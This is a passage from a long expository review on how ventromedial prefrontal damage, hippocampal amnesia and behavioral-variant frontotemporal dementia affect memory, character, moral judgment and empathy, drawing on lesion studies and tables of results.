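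Sellitto and colleagues found in 2010 that vmPFC patients discount future rewards more steeply than comparison groups, but Fellows and Farah had reported in 2005 that vmPFC patients discounted normally. In the 2005 study, the patients did name events closer to the present than healthy people did when imagining their own futures. The exact site of the damage may matter. Patients' sense of time may matter too, since Berlin and colleagues found that orbitofrontal patients overestimated how long an interval had lasted. Their longest interval was 90 seconds, however, so the finding is weak evidence about a wait of two months.

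Damage to the vmPFC may improve some choices. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* reports such an improvement in a study that included MJ, a 59-year-old man with a professional qualification whose personality had changed after a brain hemorrhage damaged his vmPFC on both sides. Being less swayed by feeling may help in a laboratory task but still cause trouble at home.

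### How patients treat other people

In a laboratory study that Schneider and Koenigs describe, vmPFC patients talked with a stranger. They used inappropriate nicknames and disclosed private matters, such as guilt over cheating on a wife, more often than healthy people did.

Games with real or hypothetical money give a more exact measure. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with an anonymous partner, and vmPFC patients share less. In the Trust Game, a partner hands over money in the hope of getting some back, and the patients return less. Both results could reflect greater selfishness. In the Ultimatum Game, a player can accept an unfair split or reject it so that both sides get nothing. vmPFC patients reject more unfair offers and so lose money themselves, but the difference shrinks when researchers make the money more visible and immediate. Anger, or a weak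 grasp of a reward that is not in front of them, would explain this pattern better than selfishness.

Patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others (Greene and Haidt, 2002). EVR ruined his own finances, and the published accounts do not describe him as cruel, although Damasio's group called his condition "acquired sociopathy."

### What relatives report

*Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (Barrash, Tranel and Anderson, 2000) reports ratings of 57 patients on the Iowa Scales of Personality Change. Seven had vmPFC damage on both sides, 14 had other prefrontal damage, and 36 had damage outside the prefrontal cortex. The seven were more likely than the 36 to have become apathetic, emotionally blunted, irritable, easily frustrated, indecisive and socially inappropriate, with poor judgment and little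 insight into the change. All seven had developed the same broad syndrome. They also differed from the 14 other prefrontal patients on several of these traits.

Seven patients cannot show which part of the prefrontal cortex matters for which trait. A much larger study from Iowa, *Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances* (Barrash, Bruss and colleagues, 2021), took this up with 182 patients. All had a single, stable injury acquired in adulthood, and half had damage in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They divided the prefrontal cortex into three sectors, the vmPFC, the dorsolateral sector and the dorsomedial sector (the upper part of the inner surface), and asked which one best predicted each type of disturbance:

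| Type of disturbance | Predicted sector | Best predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social (irritable, impatient, insensitive, inflexible, inappropriate) | vmPFC | vmPFC | 4.6% |
| Dysexecutive (poor planning, persistence and initiative) | Dorsolateral | vmPFC | 2.1% |
| Hypoemotional (blunted, apathetic, withdrawn) | Dorsomedial | Dorsomedial | 2.3% |

The 4.6 percent excludes another 4.1 percent due to the patient's sex, since men scored higher than women. As expected, a fourth type, distress, was not linked to any sector.

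The pattern changed somewhat when the researchers separated left, right and bilateral damage. Damage to the left vmPFC then best predicted emotional and social disturbance. Damage to both dorsolateral sectors best predicted dysexecutive disturbance, as the researchers had expected, but unexpectedly it also best predicted hypoemotional disturbance.

Barrash and colleagues call these relationships "decidedly modest." Even the clearest leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained, so a scan is little help in predicting how a particular patient will treat the family. Part of the problem is that 56 of the 91 prefrontal injuries reached more than one sector. Head injuries are even harder to interpret because they often damage tissue across the brain. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* found no clear relationship between the site of such injuries and the change in personality,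 and attributed this to the poor quality of the studies.

The 182 patients in the 2021 study had an average memory score of 100.2, almost exactly the population average of 100. Their scores on tests of memory, intelligence and executive function did not correlate significantly with either emotional and social disturbance or hypoemotional disturbance. How insensitive or blunted patients had become was therefore largely unrelated to how well they remembered. However, patients with more dysexecutive disturbance, such as bad planning, tended to have lower memory and intelligence scores. EVR's case suggested that character can change while memory survives, and these results extend the point to a large group.

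Patients describe themselves differently. On a standard personality questionnaire, Berlin and colleagues found that orbitofrontal patients rated themselves about as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable as healthy people did. They rated themselves less open to new experience, but so did patients with other prefrontal damage. Poor insight could explain only part of these ratings, because the same patients reported more anger, impulsiveness and inappropriate behavior than healthy people. They may notice particular outbursts without revising their general opinion of themselves.

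*Acquired Personality Disturbances After Meningioma Resection Are Strongly Associated With Impaired Quality of Life* (2020) linked the personality changes that relatives notice to worse everyday functioning in 38 people who had had a meningioma removed, 18 of whom had vmPFC damage.

### When character improves

Some relatives prefer the patient's personality after the brain damage. *When personality changes from bad to good* (2018), a BBC Future article, describes a woman known as Patient 3534, who had a brain tumor removed at 70 and was left with damage to the front of both sides of her brain. Her husband, who had known her for 58 years, said that she used to be stern, irritable and grumpy, and that after the operation she was happier, more outgoing and more talkative than ever.

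King, Manzel and colleagues (2020), in *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, looked for patients who had improved among 97 rated by a relative or friend. Improvement was most consistently associated with damage to both frontal poles (the very front of the frontal lobes) and to the front of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The patients who improved had also been more disturbed before their injury. That link may partly reflect the rating scale, on which a worse starting score leaves more room to improve.

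King and colleagues suggest that the injury dampens emotions that used to be extreme. If so, the same dampening could make an angry person easier to live with and a warm person colder. What the patient was like before would then partly determine whether relatives call the change an improvement.

Mood can also improve. Mendez and Parand (2020), in *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury*, describe a 63-year-old man who became content, light-hearted and fond of puns after a gunshot wound destroyed much of his right frontal lobe and injured the underside of the left. He had often been depressed and suicidal before the injury, but no longer was. He could still recognize emotions in faces, although his memory was impaired. Schneider and Koenigs review studies in which Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. They reported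 as much fatigue and poor sleep as the others, but less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. Feeling less guilt relieves a depressed person, but it could also make someone slower to apologize.

### Damage in childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation, but a child with early prefrontal damage may never learn. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults injured before 16 months of age. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behavior. One, a young woman, could not keep a job, never expressed guilt and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Unlike EVR, both also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. The researchers concluded that the damage had kept them from acquiring social conventions and moral rules.

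Children learn many rules from how bad it feels to break them, so under the somatic marker hypothesis, a child who doesn't connect an act with that feeling may learn little from punishment. J.P., born in 1912, seems to fit this explanation. His right frontal lobe was missing or badly shrunken, and his left was also damaged. By the age of two or three he was wandering more than a mile from home without fear, and neither scoldings nor whippings stopped him. He was expelled from school, repeatedly stole cars for joyrides and never held a job for more than a few months. Doctors found that he had average intelligence and no trouble with his memory.

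J.P. did learn some social conventions. He was excessively polite to adults, though other children heartily disliked him. His manners suggest that he could learn the forms of good behavior without much of the concern for others that usually goes with them. Years of rejection and expulsion must also have deprived him of practice with other people, so the injury may not have directly caused all of his later trouble.

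In *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex in the first years of life*, Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009) checked whether J.P. was typical. They studied all seven patients in the Iowa registry who had acquired prefrontal damage between the prenatal period and 62 months of age. Six had severe social impairment, five of them with generally normal intelligence, and none of the three adults could live independently. Seven people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes did not show this profile. But the psychologist who rated the patients' behavior knew the purpose of the study. Two of the seven patients also match the adults in the 1999 study in sex, type of injury and age at injury, so the two studies probably share patients.

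These cases do not point clearly to the vmPFC either. Three of the six socially impaired patients had no damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes' underside, a central part of the vmPFC. The patient with the most severe damage there, all of it on the right, was the girl who got on nearly normally at school. She was the oldest at the time of injury, at just over five, and may have learned a good deal by then. She was only nine at her last evaluation. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man who became impulsive and disinhibited after a childhood injury but kept a good verbal memory, and notes that such problems sometimes appear only later, when life makes greater social demands.

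## The double dissociation between amnesia and character change

Henry Molaison lost his memory but stayed courteous. Many people with vmPFC damage score normally on memory tests but become irritable, tactless and rash. Neuropsychologists call this kind of contrast a double dissociation, in which one patient group fails task A but passes task B, and another does the reverse. It suggests that memory and character depend on different brain processes, although neither half of the contrast is as clear-cut as it first appears.

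### Why one kind of patient is not enough

Molaison's case alone does not show that memory and social behavior depend on separate abilities, because both might draw on a single general capacity, with memory needing more of it. Suppose memory needs 70 percent of that capacity and manners need 40 percent. A patient left with 50 percent after an injury would fail memory tests and still be polite. Tim Shallice, a British neuropsychologist, discussed this problem in 1988 under the name "resource artefacts."

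Patients with the reverse pattern rule out this explanation, because if memory needs at least as much capacity as manners, nobody with too little for manners could have enough for memory. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber, who later studied Molaison with Milner and Corkin, argued that to show that damage in one place has a specific effect, researchers must also find damage elsewhere that has the opposite effect. Bates describes this as the first clear working definition of double dissociation.

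Researchers can easily find dissociations that aren't real. They have usually identified one when a patient's score is abnormal on one task and within the normal range on another. But a patient can score just below the cutoff on memory and just above it on planning, so that the two scores barely differ. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* tested this rule on simulated data and found that it often misidentified healthy people as having dissociations. Such errors became rare when the rule also required an unusually large difference between the two scores.

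Character is also difficult to assess because there is no passing score for it. Researchers have to rely on relatives' ratings, choices made in the laboratory, and answers to hypothetical dilemmas.

### The two groups side by side

McCormick and colleagues compared the two kinds of patient in their 2018 review of lesion studies. The main contrasts are these:

| | Damage to both hippocampi | Damage to the vmPFC on both sides |
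|---|---|---|
| Autobiographical memory | Personal facts survive, but even single moments lack vivid detail | Single moments can be detailed, but whole events are sketchy |
| Iowa Gambling Task | No preference for any deck | Preference for the risky decks |
| Delay discounting | Normal, unless the task relies on imagining the future | Usually steeper than normal |
| Moral dilemmas | Usually less willing to harm one person to save several | More willing |
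| Personality ratings | More easily overwhelmed, dependent and withdrawn | More irritable, emotionally blunted and inappropriate |
| Insight | Usually aware of the memory problem | Often unaware of the change |

Delay discounting gives the clearest contrast. Patients with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine future events, yet they are generally as willing as other people to wait for a larger reward. Healthy people become more willing to wait if they first imagine how they would spend the money, for example $42 at a theater in two months. Imagining this did not have the same effect on patients with hippocampal damage, presumably because they could not picture the scene.

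Hippocampal and vmPFC patients both do badly at the gambling task, so the total score doesn't distinguish them, but they make different mistakes. The hippocampal patients sweated in anticipation of the cards and after wins and losses, but never settled on the good decks. They failed even when the next card came without a pause, so forgetting during the wait cannot fully explain their poor performance. They seem not to have learned which decks were good, whereas vmPFC patients chase large recent wins.

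A textbook double dissociation would require patients with vmPFC damage to do well on tests of autobiographical memory, but on some of these tests they don't.

### Moral dilemmas after vmPFC damage

The best-known evidence that the two groups differ in their values comes from imaginary dilemmas. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients who had acquired vmPFC damage on both sides as adults, and compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose injuries had spared the regions thought to matter most for emotion.

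Each participant read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal," such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. The other 21 were "personal" and much more upsetting, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The researchers then split the personal scenarios by how much people disagreed about them. In eight low-conflict scenarios, nearly everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer, such as refusing to abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. The 13 high-conflict scenarios, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group, divided people. Answering "yes" to these is called utilitarian because it favors the best total outcome, while answering "no" is called deontological because it reflects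 the view that some acts are wrong even if they would save more lives.

The vmPFC patients answered normally on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, and all six rejected every low-conflict act. But on each of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, a larger share of them said yes than in either comparison group. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients.

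Healthy raters had found the low-conflict and high-conflict acts about equally upsetting, so emotional content alone can't explain why the patients' answers were unusual on only one set. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew two rules, to avoid harming people and to save as many as possible. Abandoning the baby would save no one, so the rule against harm was enough for them to reject it. In the high-conflict scenarios the rules clash, and most people's horror at the act inclines them to say no. The patients felt less of that horror and chose to save more people.

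Other measurements support this account. All six patients had weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures, such as scenes of disaster and mutilation. A clinician who did not know the hypothesis rated the patients' everyday feelings from interviews and family reports, and judged five of the six severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The picture test was separate from the moral dilemmas, but a later experiment by Moretto and colleagues recorded skin conductance during personal dilemmas and also found reduced arousal. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites that result and several other studies that found the same shift in judgment after vmPFC damage.

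These patients are less useful as examples of intact memory. Their general memory scores ranged from 59 to 109, where 100 is average, and two of the six scored below the normal range, at 59 and 74. Both were also among the five with severe loss of empathy and guilt. Only four of the six combined a change in social feeling with a normal memory score.

### Moral dilemmas in hippocampal amnesia

In 2016 McCormick and colleagues gave the same 50 scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men in London. The patients had had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that can shrink the hippocampi. Scans showed that their hippocampi were 17 percent smaller than the controls' on the left and 12 percent smaller on the right, with no shrinkage in the amygdala or elsewhere. Their amnesia was milder than Molaison's. When they recalled events from their lives, they gave an average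 of 33 episodic details, compared with 51 in a separate healthy group, but they gave as many factual details as that group.

This table shows how often each group said yes:

| Scenario | Hippocampal patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low-conflict | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high-conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Poor memory for the text probably didn't cause it, because the patients coped with the other scenarios and none reported losing track of a story.

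In interviews afterward, most of the healthy men said they first felt horror, then reconsidered because of the lives they could save. Many had pictured the high-conflict scenes in detail and worked out policies as they went along, for instance that killing is excusable if the victim is already fatally wounded. The patients mostly reported a gut feeling against hurting anyone, and said they had pictured the high-conflict scenes no more than the others. McCormick and colleagues conclude that people normally overcome their first revulsion by picturing the good outcome, and that patients who cannot picture it do not overcome theirs. Amnesia might also have affected the patients' answers more simply, by making it hard to build up a policy over 50 scenarios.

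The skin conductance results only partly fit the emotional explanation. The patients had stronger responses than the controls to the high-conflict dilemmas, but also to the non-moral scenarios, such as one about harvesting turnips. The difference did not vary significantly between types of scenario. The patients may have been more aroused throughout the session, perhaps because a long test is stressful for someone who knows his memory is poor.

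McCormick and colleagues also compared their patients' approval rate of 33.8 percent directly with the 70.5 percent of the six vmPFC patients in Iowa. This comparison leaves out an apparent difference between the healthy groups in the two studies. An approval rate of 70.5 percent means odds of 0.705/0.295, or about 2.4. Dividing by the reported odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of about 0.51 for the healthy people in Iowa, or an approval rate of roughly 34 percent. By this estimate, the London patients approved about as often as healthy Iowans, while the healthy Londoners' rate was close to that of the Iowa patients.

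The gap could be due to chance, nationality or sex, since the London participants were all men. The two patient groups still differed from their own controls in opposite directions. But if the 11 London controls were unusually willing to approve of harm, the five patients may have been closer to normal than they appeared.

*Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) found no lean against harm in patients with amnesia. McCormick and colleagues point out that these patients had damage beyond the hippocampi, possibly including the amygdala. They also suspect that the wording affected the result, because Craver's team asked whether an act was morally acceptable, which may stir less emotion than "Would you do it?"

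Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested the effect of wording by asking the moral question in both personal and abstract terms. The wording made no difference to patients or controls. With either wording, the amnesic patients were less willing than controls to approve of harm and rated the acts as more emotionally intense. The one exception was a patient whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. This result supports the London finding and suggests that amygdala damage is a better explanation than wording for the study that found no effect.

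But damage to the amygdala does not always have that effect. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) studied five people who had lost only the basolateral part of the amygdala, on both sides. These people refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. The researchers think this part of the amygdala helps people base a choice on its expected outcome. So a strong reluctance to cause harm can also follow damage outside the hippocampus, and memory loss may not be its cause.

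Korsakoff syndrome is a severe amnesia caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* reports that patients with the syndrome judged moral violations less wrong than healthy people did and were more willing to commit everyday ones. Their moral reasoning was also less mature, especially about their own conduct. Some of these differences may predate the illness, since the patients reported more delinquency before it, and those with the most delinquent pasts reasoned least maturely. Korsakoff syndrome also often impairs frontal lobe functions. Amnesia can therefore accompany either stricter or more lenient moral judgments, depending on its cause.

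*The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* also discusses an experiment in which both lesion groups took the same test of how they judge other people. Participants formed an opinion of a stranger's character and could then revise it. After learning that the stranger had done something morally wrong, vmPFC patients barely changed their opinion, while hippocampal patients changed theirs even more than healthy people did. This is better evidence of a real contrast than the comparison between London and Iowa, because one research team tested both groups with the same materials.

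### What vmPFC damage does to memory

Brain imaging links both the vmPFC and the hippocampus to remembering the past and imagining the future, which Verfaellie (2019) attributes to one core network. One would therefore expect damage to the vmPFC to affect memory. Some early studies of frontal lobe patients reported dense amnesia, while others found almost no impairment.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the researchers asked patients to describe. In *Differential contributions of hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex to self-projection and self-referential processing* (2015), Kurczek, Wechsler and colleagues had patients recall events, then pick one moment from an event and describe it. Patients with medial prefrontal damage gave as much detail as healthy people, while those with hippocampal damage gave less. In 2016, Bertossi and colleagues asked patients with ventromedial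 prefrontal damage to describe whole events, which lasted from minutes to most of a day. These patients recalled far less than healthy people about both the recent and the distant past.

McCormick and colleagues infer that patients with hippocampal damage have trouble constructing even one scene, whereas vmPFC patients can construct a scene but have trouble moving on to the next. *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* makes a similar distinction, noting that hippocampal patients mainly leave out spatial details.

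Frontal patients may also fail to recall events because they search their memory poorly. In an early study, their failures to recall their own lives were more closely associated with poor planning than with low scores on standard memory tests. Another team followed patients over time and later asked them about 16 events from that period. The frontal patients recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people, but described the ones they recalled just as fully. Only one of them had damage confined to the vmPFC, so this result may reflect damage to neighboring regions more than damage to the vmPFC itself.

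The 2015 experiment also found a double dissociation within a single study. According to *The role of the pre-commissural fornix in episodic autobiographical memory and simulation*, patients with medial prefrontal damage told detailed stories but mentioned themselves less often than healthy people did. Patients with hippocampal damage mentioned themselves as often as healthy people, but their stories had little detail. This suggests that brain damage can affect the detail in a story and the teller's presence in it separately. Self-reference is not a measure of character, however, since a person can say "I" less often without becoming less kind.

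Some results also conflict. Kurczek and colleagues concluded that patients with medial prefrontal damage can still project themselves into other times. But *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage* found that all seven of its vmPFC patients made abnormally many errors when taking a future viewpoint, compared with three of seven patients with damage elsewhere. Describing a future scene and judging events from a future date may be different skills.

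The most dramatic memory problem after vmPFC damage is confabulation. Some patients act on their false memories, for example by setting off to catch a train to a job they left years ago. Confabulation mainly results from damage to the rearmost part of the vmPFC and the adjoining basal forebrain. It can fade over time, but researchers don't know whether the false memories stop or patients learn to distrust them. McCormick and colleagues know of no equivalent in people with hippocampal damage, who may get facts wrong but tell consistent stories.

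A man called L.G., whose vmPFC had been damaged by a ruptured aneurysm, made such an error when a researcher asked him to walk from the center of his hometown to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned toward a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have gone. Frequent reminders of his destination kept him on the right route. He still had the information but had followed an old habit instead.

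A ruptured aneurysm can sever different fibers in different patients, which makes all these findings harder to interpret. Four of the six patients in the Iowa dilemma study had had a ruptured aneurysm. When such a patient forgets, the cause may be the loss of vmPFC tissue, a severed connection between the hippocampus and a region it works with, or damage to the basal forebrain.

### How people with amnesia change

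Relatives rated the five London men with hippocampal amnesia as changed on the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, and most of the men told McCormick and colleagues that they had become more emotional or more nervous around people. These reports count against the other half of the double dissociation, which requires people with hippocampal amnesia to keep their character.

The researchers compared the relatives' ratings with those of the seven vmPFC patients whom Barrash and colleagues had described in 2000:

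| Change in rating | Hippocampal patients | vmPFC patients |
|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Inappropriate emotion | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Easily overwhelmed | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Social withdrawal | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the fourth was borderline. The groups did not differ reliably on most of the 24 traits, including insensitivity and impulsivity, but with only five and seven patients in the groups, the comparison could detect only large differences. The two studies also used different rating scales, and testing 24 traits without correcting for multiple comparisons should produce about one significant difference by chance. The irritability result is the most convincing, because the relatives of the London men reported almost no change.

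Claims that amnesia makes people anxious deserve some caution. The 2018 review cites the London men as scoring higher on anxiety and depression, but in the 2016 paper their scores on a standard questionnaire for both matched the controls'. The men and their relatives did describe nervousness in company, which is understandable when they meet people they may be expected to know.

Amnesia might also affect feelings more directly. In one experiment, patients with hippocampal damage watched sad or happy film clips and stayed sad or happy long after forgetting the films. Molaison likewise still felt uneasy on the drive to Boston, though he had forgotten the hospital visits. A person who often feels upset without knowing why could well become wary.

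Rubin and colleagues also list empathy among the abilities to which the hippocampus contributes. Some studies have found less empathy in people with hippocampal damage, possibly because they cannot vividly imagine another person's situation. They usually do as well as healthy people on tests of working out what someone else believes or feels. But one patient who had been amnesic since early in life had trouble inferring the experiences of people she knew, although she could infer those of strangers. This may be because general knowledge about people is enough for judging a stranger, while judging a friend depends on remembering what the friend has been through.

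*Memory as Social Glue*, which described K.C., found that amnesia also shrinks a person's social circle but does not destroy it. Another report followed a woman with hippocampal amnesia who raised two children and kept a few close friends, with a lot of help from her husband and parents. Her life was much narrower than before, but she evidently still cared about the people in it.

### Could a single system produce both patterns?

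Even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that memory and character have separate systems. In 1995 David Plaut described an artificial neural network trained to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of its connections mostly harmed the reading of abstract words, while severe damage to another set mostly harmed the reading of concrete ones. Yet Plaut had not built separate parts for the two kinds of words, and the network used both sets of connections to read both kinds.

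Chater makes a similar point with a thought experiment in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*. Suppose tasks A and B use the same machinery except for one small component each. Damage to either component would produce half of a double dissociation, even though the tasks share nearly all their machinery.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can produce a double dissociation, for instance if more of it improves one task and worsens the other. They propose looking instead for a "reversed association", which requires at least three groups or conditions. Scores on two tasks must rise together between some of these and move in opposite directions between others. A single process cannot produce this pattern if more of it always helps or always harms a given task.

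The lesion studies come close to showing a reversed association, if each patient group is compared with its own controls. Healthy people recall more detail than hippocampal patients and are more willing to approve of harm. Patients with vmPFC damage are more willing still, but they recall whole events less well than healthy people do. Their poor recall undermines the textbook contrast, but a reversed association requires it. However, the recall scores and the moral judgments come mostly from different patients in different laboratories, so a firm test would have to measure both in the same people.

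Plaut's model also suggests a reply to his objection. Its two sets of connections had different jobs. One produced a first estimate of a word's meaning and the other cleaned it up, and concrete words relied more on the cleaning up. The double dissociation was a reliable sign of a division of labor, but it would have been a mistake to infer from the names of the tasks how the labor was divided.

McCormick and colleagues propose, in an account they call tentative, that the vmPFC starts a sequence of mental scenes and keeps it going, while the hippocampus builds each scene. This explains why damage to either region impairs memory for events. It explains irritability and lost guilt less well, because they seem to involve more than a shortage of mental scenes.

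These findings show that memory and character can be impaired separately, but they contradict the claim that the hippocampus handles memory and the vmPFC handles character. Hippocampal damage can severely impair memory for events without producing the irritability, steep discounting and poor insight that often follow vmPFC damage. And vmPFC damage can blunt empathy and guilt in people who score normally on standard memory tests, as it did in four of the six patients in the Iowa dilemma study. Severe impairment of one is therefore not enough to cause the typical impairment of the other. This holds even if both rely on one connected network, and even though some patients lose both, like the other two in that study.

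## How behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia changes empathy, restraint and values

Like vmPFC damage, bvFTD can blunt empathy and weaken restraint. Researchers have partly traced how clumped proteins lead to these changes in behavior, although most of the evidence is correlational.

### Proteins and von Economo neurons

Two of the three proteins involved in bvFTD, TDP-43 and FUS, normally work in the cell's nucleus, where they help edit the RNA copied from genes. In some patients, one of them leaves the nucleus and clumps in the rest of the cell, which can eventually kill the cell. In others, tau forms the clumps. Gami-Patel, Scarioni and colleagues explain in *The severity of behavioural symptoms in FTD is linked to the loss* (2022) that mutations in the genes C9orf72 and GRN lead to clumps of TDP-43 and mutations in MAPT to clumps of tau, while the known FUS cases are not inherited.

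All three proteins can produce similar behavior, perhaps because they damage the same cells. The main candidates are von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells found almost entirely in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the front of the insula. Nobody knows what they do, but their location and their presence in very social animals such as great apes, whales and elephants suggest a role in social emotion.

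Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013) counted von Economo neurons in the right anterior cingulate cortex after death (*von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*). Healthy people had 501 per 10,000 neighboring neurons, and 21 people with bvFTD had 233. Ten people with Alzheimer's disease had 352, which did not differ significantly from either group. An earlier study of seven bvFTD brains found a larger loss, 74 percent.

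The ratio was lowest, at about 190, in the 13 bvFTD brains with the least visible shrinkage. This could mean that von Economo neurons die first and neighboring neurons die later. Or people who die with little shrinkage may have a somewhat different form of the disease.

Gami-Patel and colleagues compared cell counts with the medical records of 63 people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease. Those with fewer von Economo neurons tended to have had more behavioral symptoms in the first three years of illness. The correlation was −0.37, so the counts account for about 14 percent of the variation in symptoms. The researchers found a clear loss of these neurons in cases with TDP-43 or FUS but not in those with tau. However, ten of the 14 tau cases carried the same mutation, and Lin, Nana and colleagues (2019), in *Preferential tau aggregation in von Economo neurons and fork cells*,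 found that tau gathers in these neurons in people with certain other MAPT variants.

The loss of von Economo neurons is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* points out that they make up only 1 to 2 percent of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate cortex, too few to account for the region's severe early shrinkage. Some people with Alzheimer's disease also develop behavioral symptoms much like those of bvFTD. Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022), in *The behavioral variant of Alzheimer's disease does not show a selective loss*, found no selective loss of von Economo neurons in these people, so conduct can evidently change without it.

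### What the salience network does

The anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula are the hubs of the salience network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together. The network also includes deeper structures such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Something is salient if it stands out as important right now, like the smell of smoke or a friend's trembling voice.

*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* proposes that the insula combines signals from inside the body, such as a racing heart, into a feeling. In this model, the anterior cingulate cortex then engages attention and planning so that the person can respond.

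Suppose a man's wife starts crying at dinner. Normally his body reacts, he feels alarmed or sorry, and he stops eating to ask what is wrong. If the network has failed, he may still be able to say that she is crying, that people cry when they are sad and that a husband ought to comfort his wife, because this long-held knowledge depends largely on other brain regions. But her crying no longer feels more urgent than his food, so he carries on eating.

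This resembles Damasio's account of EVR, who could list sensible options without feeling drawn to any of them. But the somatic marker hypothesis is mainly about choosing between options. A failing salience network would cause trouble before that stage, because the man at dinner may not notice that there is anything to decide.

Lindberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Altered Empathy Processing in Frontotemporal Dementia*, scanned the brains of 28 people with bvFTD and 28 healthy people as they looked at photographs of a needle pricking a hand or a cotton swab touching it. In regions linked to sharing another person's feelings, the signal was about 21 percent higher for the needle than for the swab in healthy people, but no higher in the patients. The groups did not differ significantly in regions linked to working out what another person feels. These results roughly fit the idea that patients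 still understand that needles hurt but are less moved by it.

Relatives also tended to give higher ratings for empathic concern to patients with stronger brain responses (a correlation of 0.50). Oddly, the relatives' average rating of the patients, 3.14, was about the same as the healthy volunteers' average rating of themselves, 3.11. People may judge themselves more strictly than they judge a sick husband or wife, but the similar ratings make the study better evidence about brain responses than about how much empathy the patients had lost in daily life.

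Toller, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Divergent patterns of loss of interpersonal warmth in frontotemporal dementia syndromes*, linked the network to warmth. Relatives and friends of 21 people with early bvFTD used the Interpersonal Adjectives Scale to rate them as they were before the illness and at the time of the study. The patients' mean warmth score fell from 48.3 to 31.3 (the average person scores 50). Healthy people's ratings hardly changed over five years.

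The amount of change varied between patients. To distinguish real change from ordinary noise, the researchers divided each person's change in warmth by the standard error of the change scores in the healthy group. By this measure, eight of the 21 patients had fallen to an abnormally low level of warmth, and seven had become colder but stayed within the normal range. The other six had not become reliably colder.

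Across the whole sample, people whose salience network was more tightly connected were warmer. The volume of the same regions did not predict warmth, so the network may weaken before it visibly shrinks. But the analysis pooled healthy people with patients who had four different dementias, which makes a relationship easier to find. The researchers also excluded 17 other people with bvFTD, mostly or entirely because they moved too much in the scanner. If these patients were more restless, the sample may underrepresent people with poor self-control.

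### Apathy, disinhibition, compulsions and eating

Early in the disease, patients often lose motivation and restraint as well as warmth. *Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia* reports early apathy or inertia in about 84 percent of patients and disinhibition in about 76 percent, so most must have both. The symptoms listed in *Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia*, a clinical review, suggest that the same patient may give up hobbies and stop seeing friends, yet spend recklessly and make sexual remarks.

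Apathy and disinhibition could both follow from losing the feeling that things matter, even though they look like opposites. Someone who doesn't feel that a neighbor's embarrassment matters has less reason to hold back a rude remark. The same person may also have less reason to go outside if the garden doesn't feel important. This loss can't explain every change, because someone who felt nothing would have no urge to overspend or binge. Some appetites clearly survive or even grow stronger.

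The best recent comparison of these symptoms comes from Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*. They studied 26 people with bvFTD, 18 healthy people and 21 people with semantic dementia, a label that covers both the semantic language variant and the right temporal variant. Relatives or other informants rated how often various problems had occurred in the past month. These are average scores as a percentage of the maximum:

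| Problem | bvFTD | Semantic dementia | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor motivation | 71.5 | 32.1 | 2.2 |
| Changed eating | 60.6 | 31.3 | 0.7 |
| Repetitive behavior | 60.3 | 47.3 | 6.9 |
| Abnormal behavior | 55.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 |

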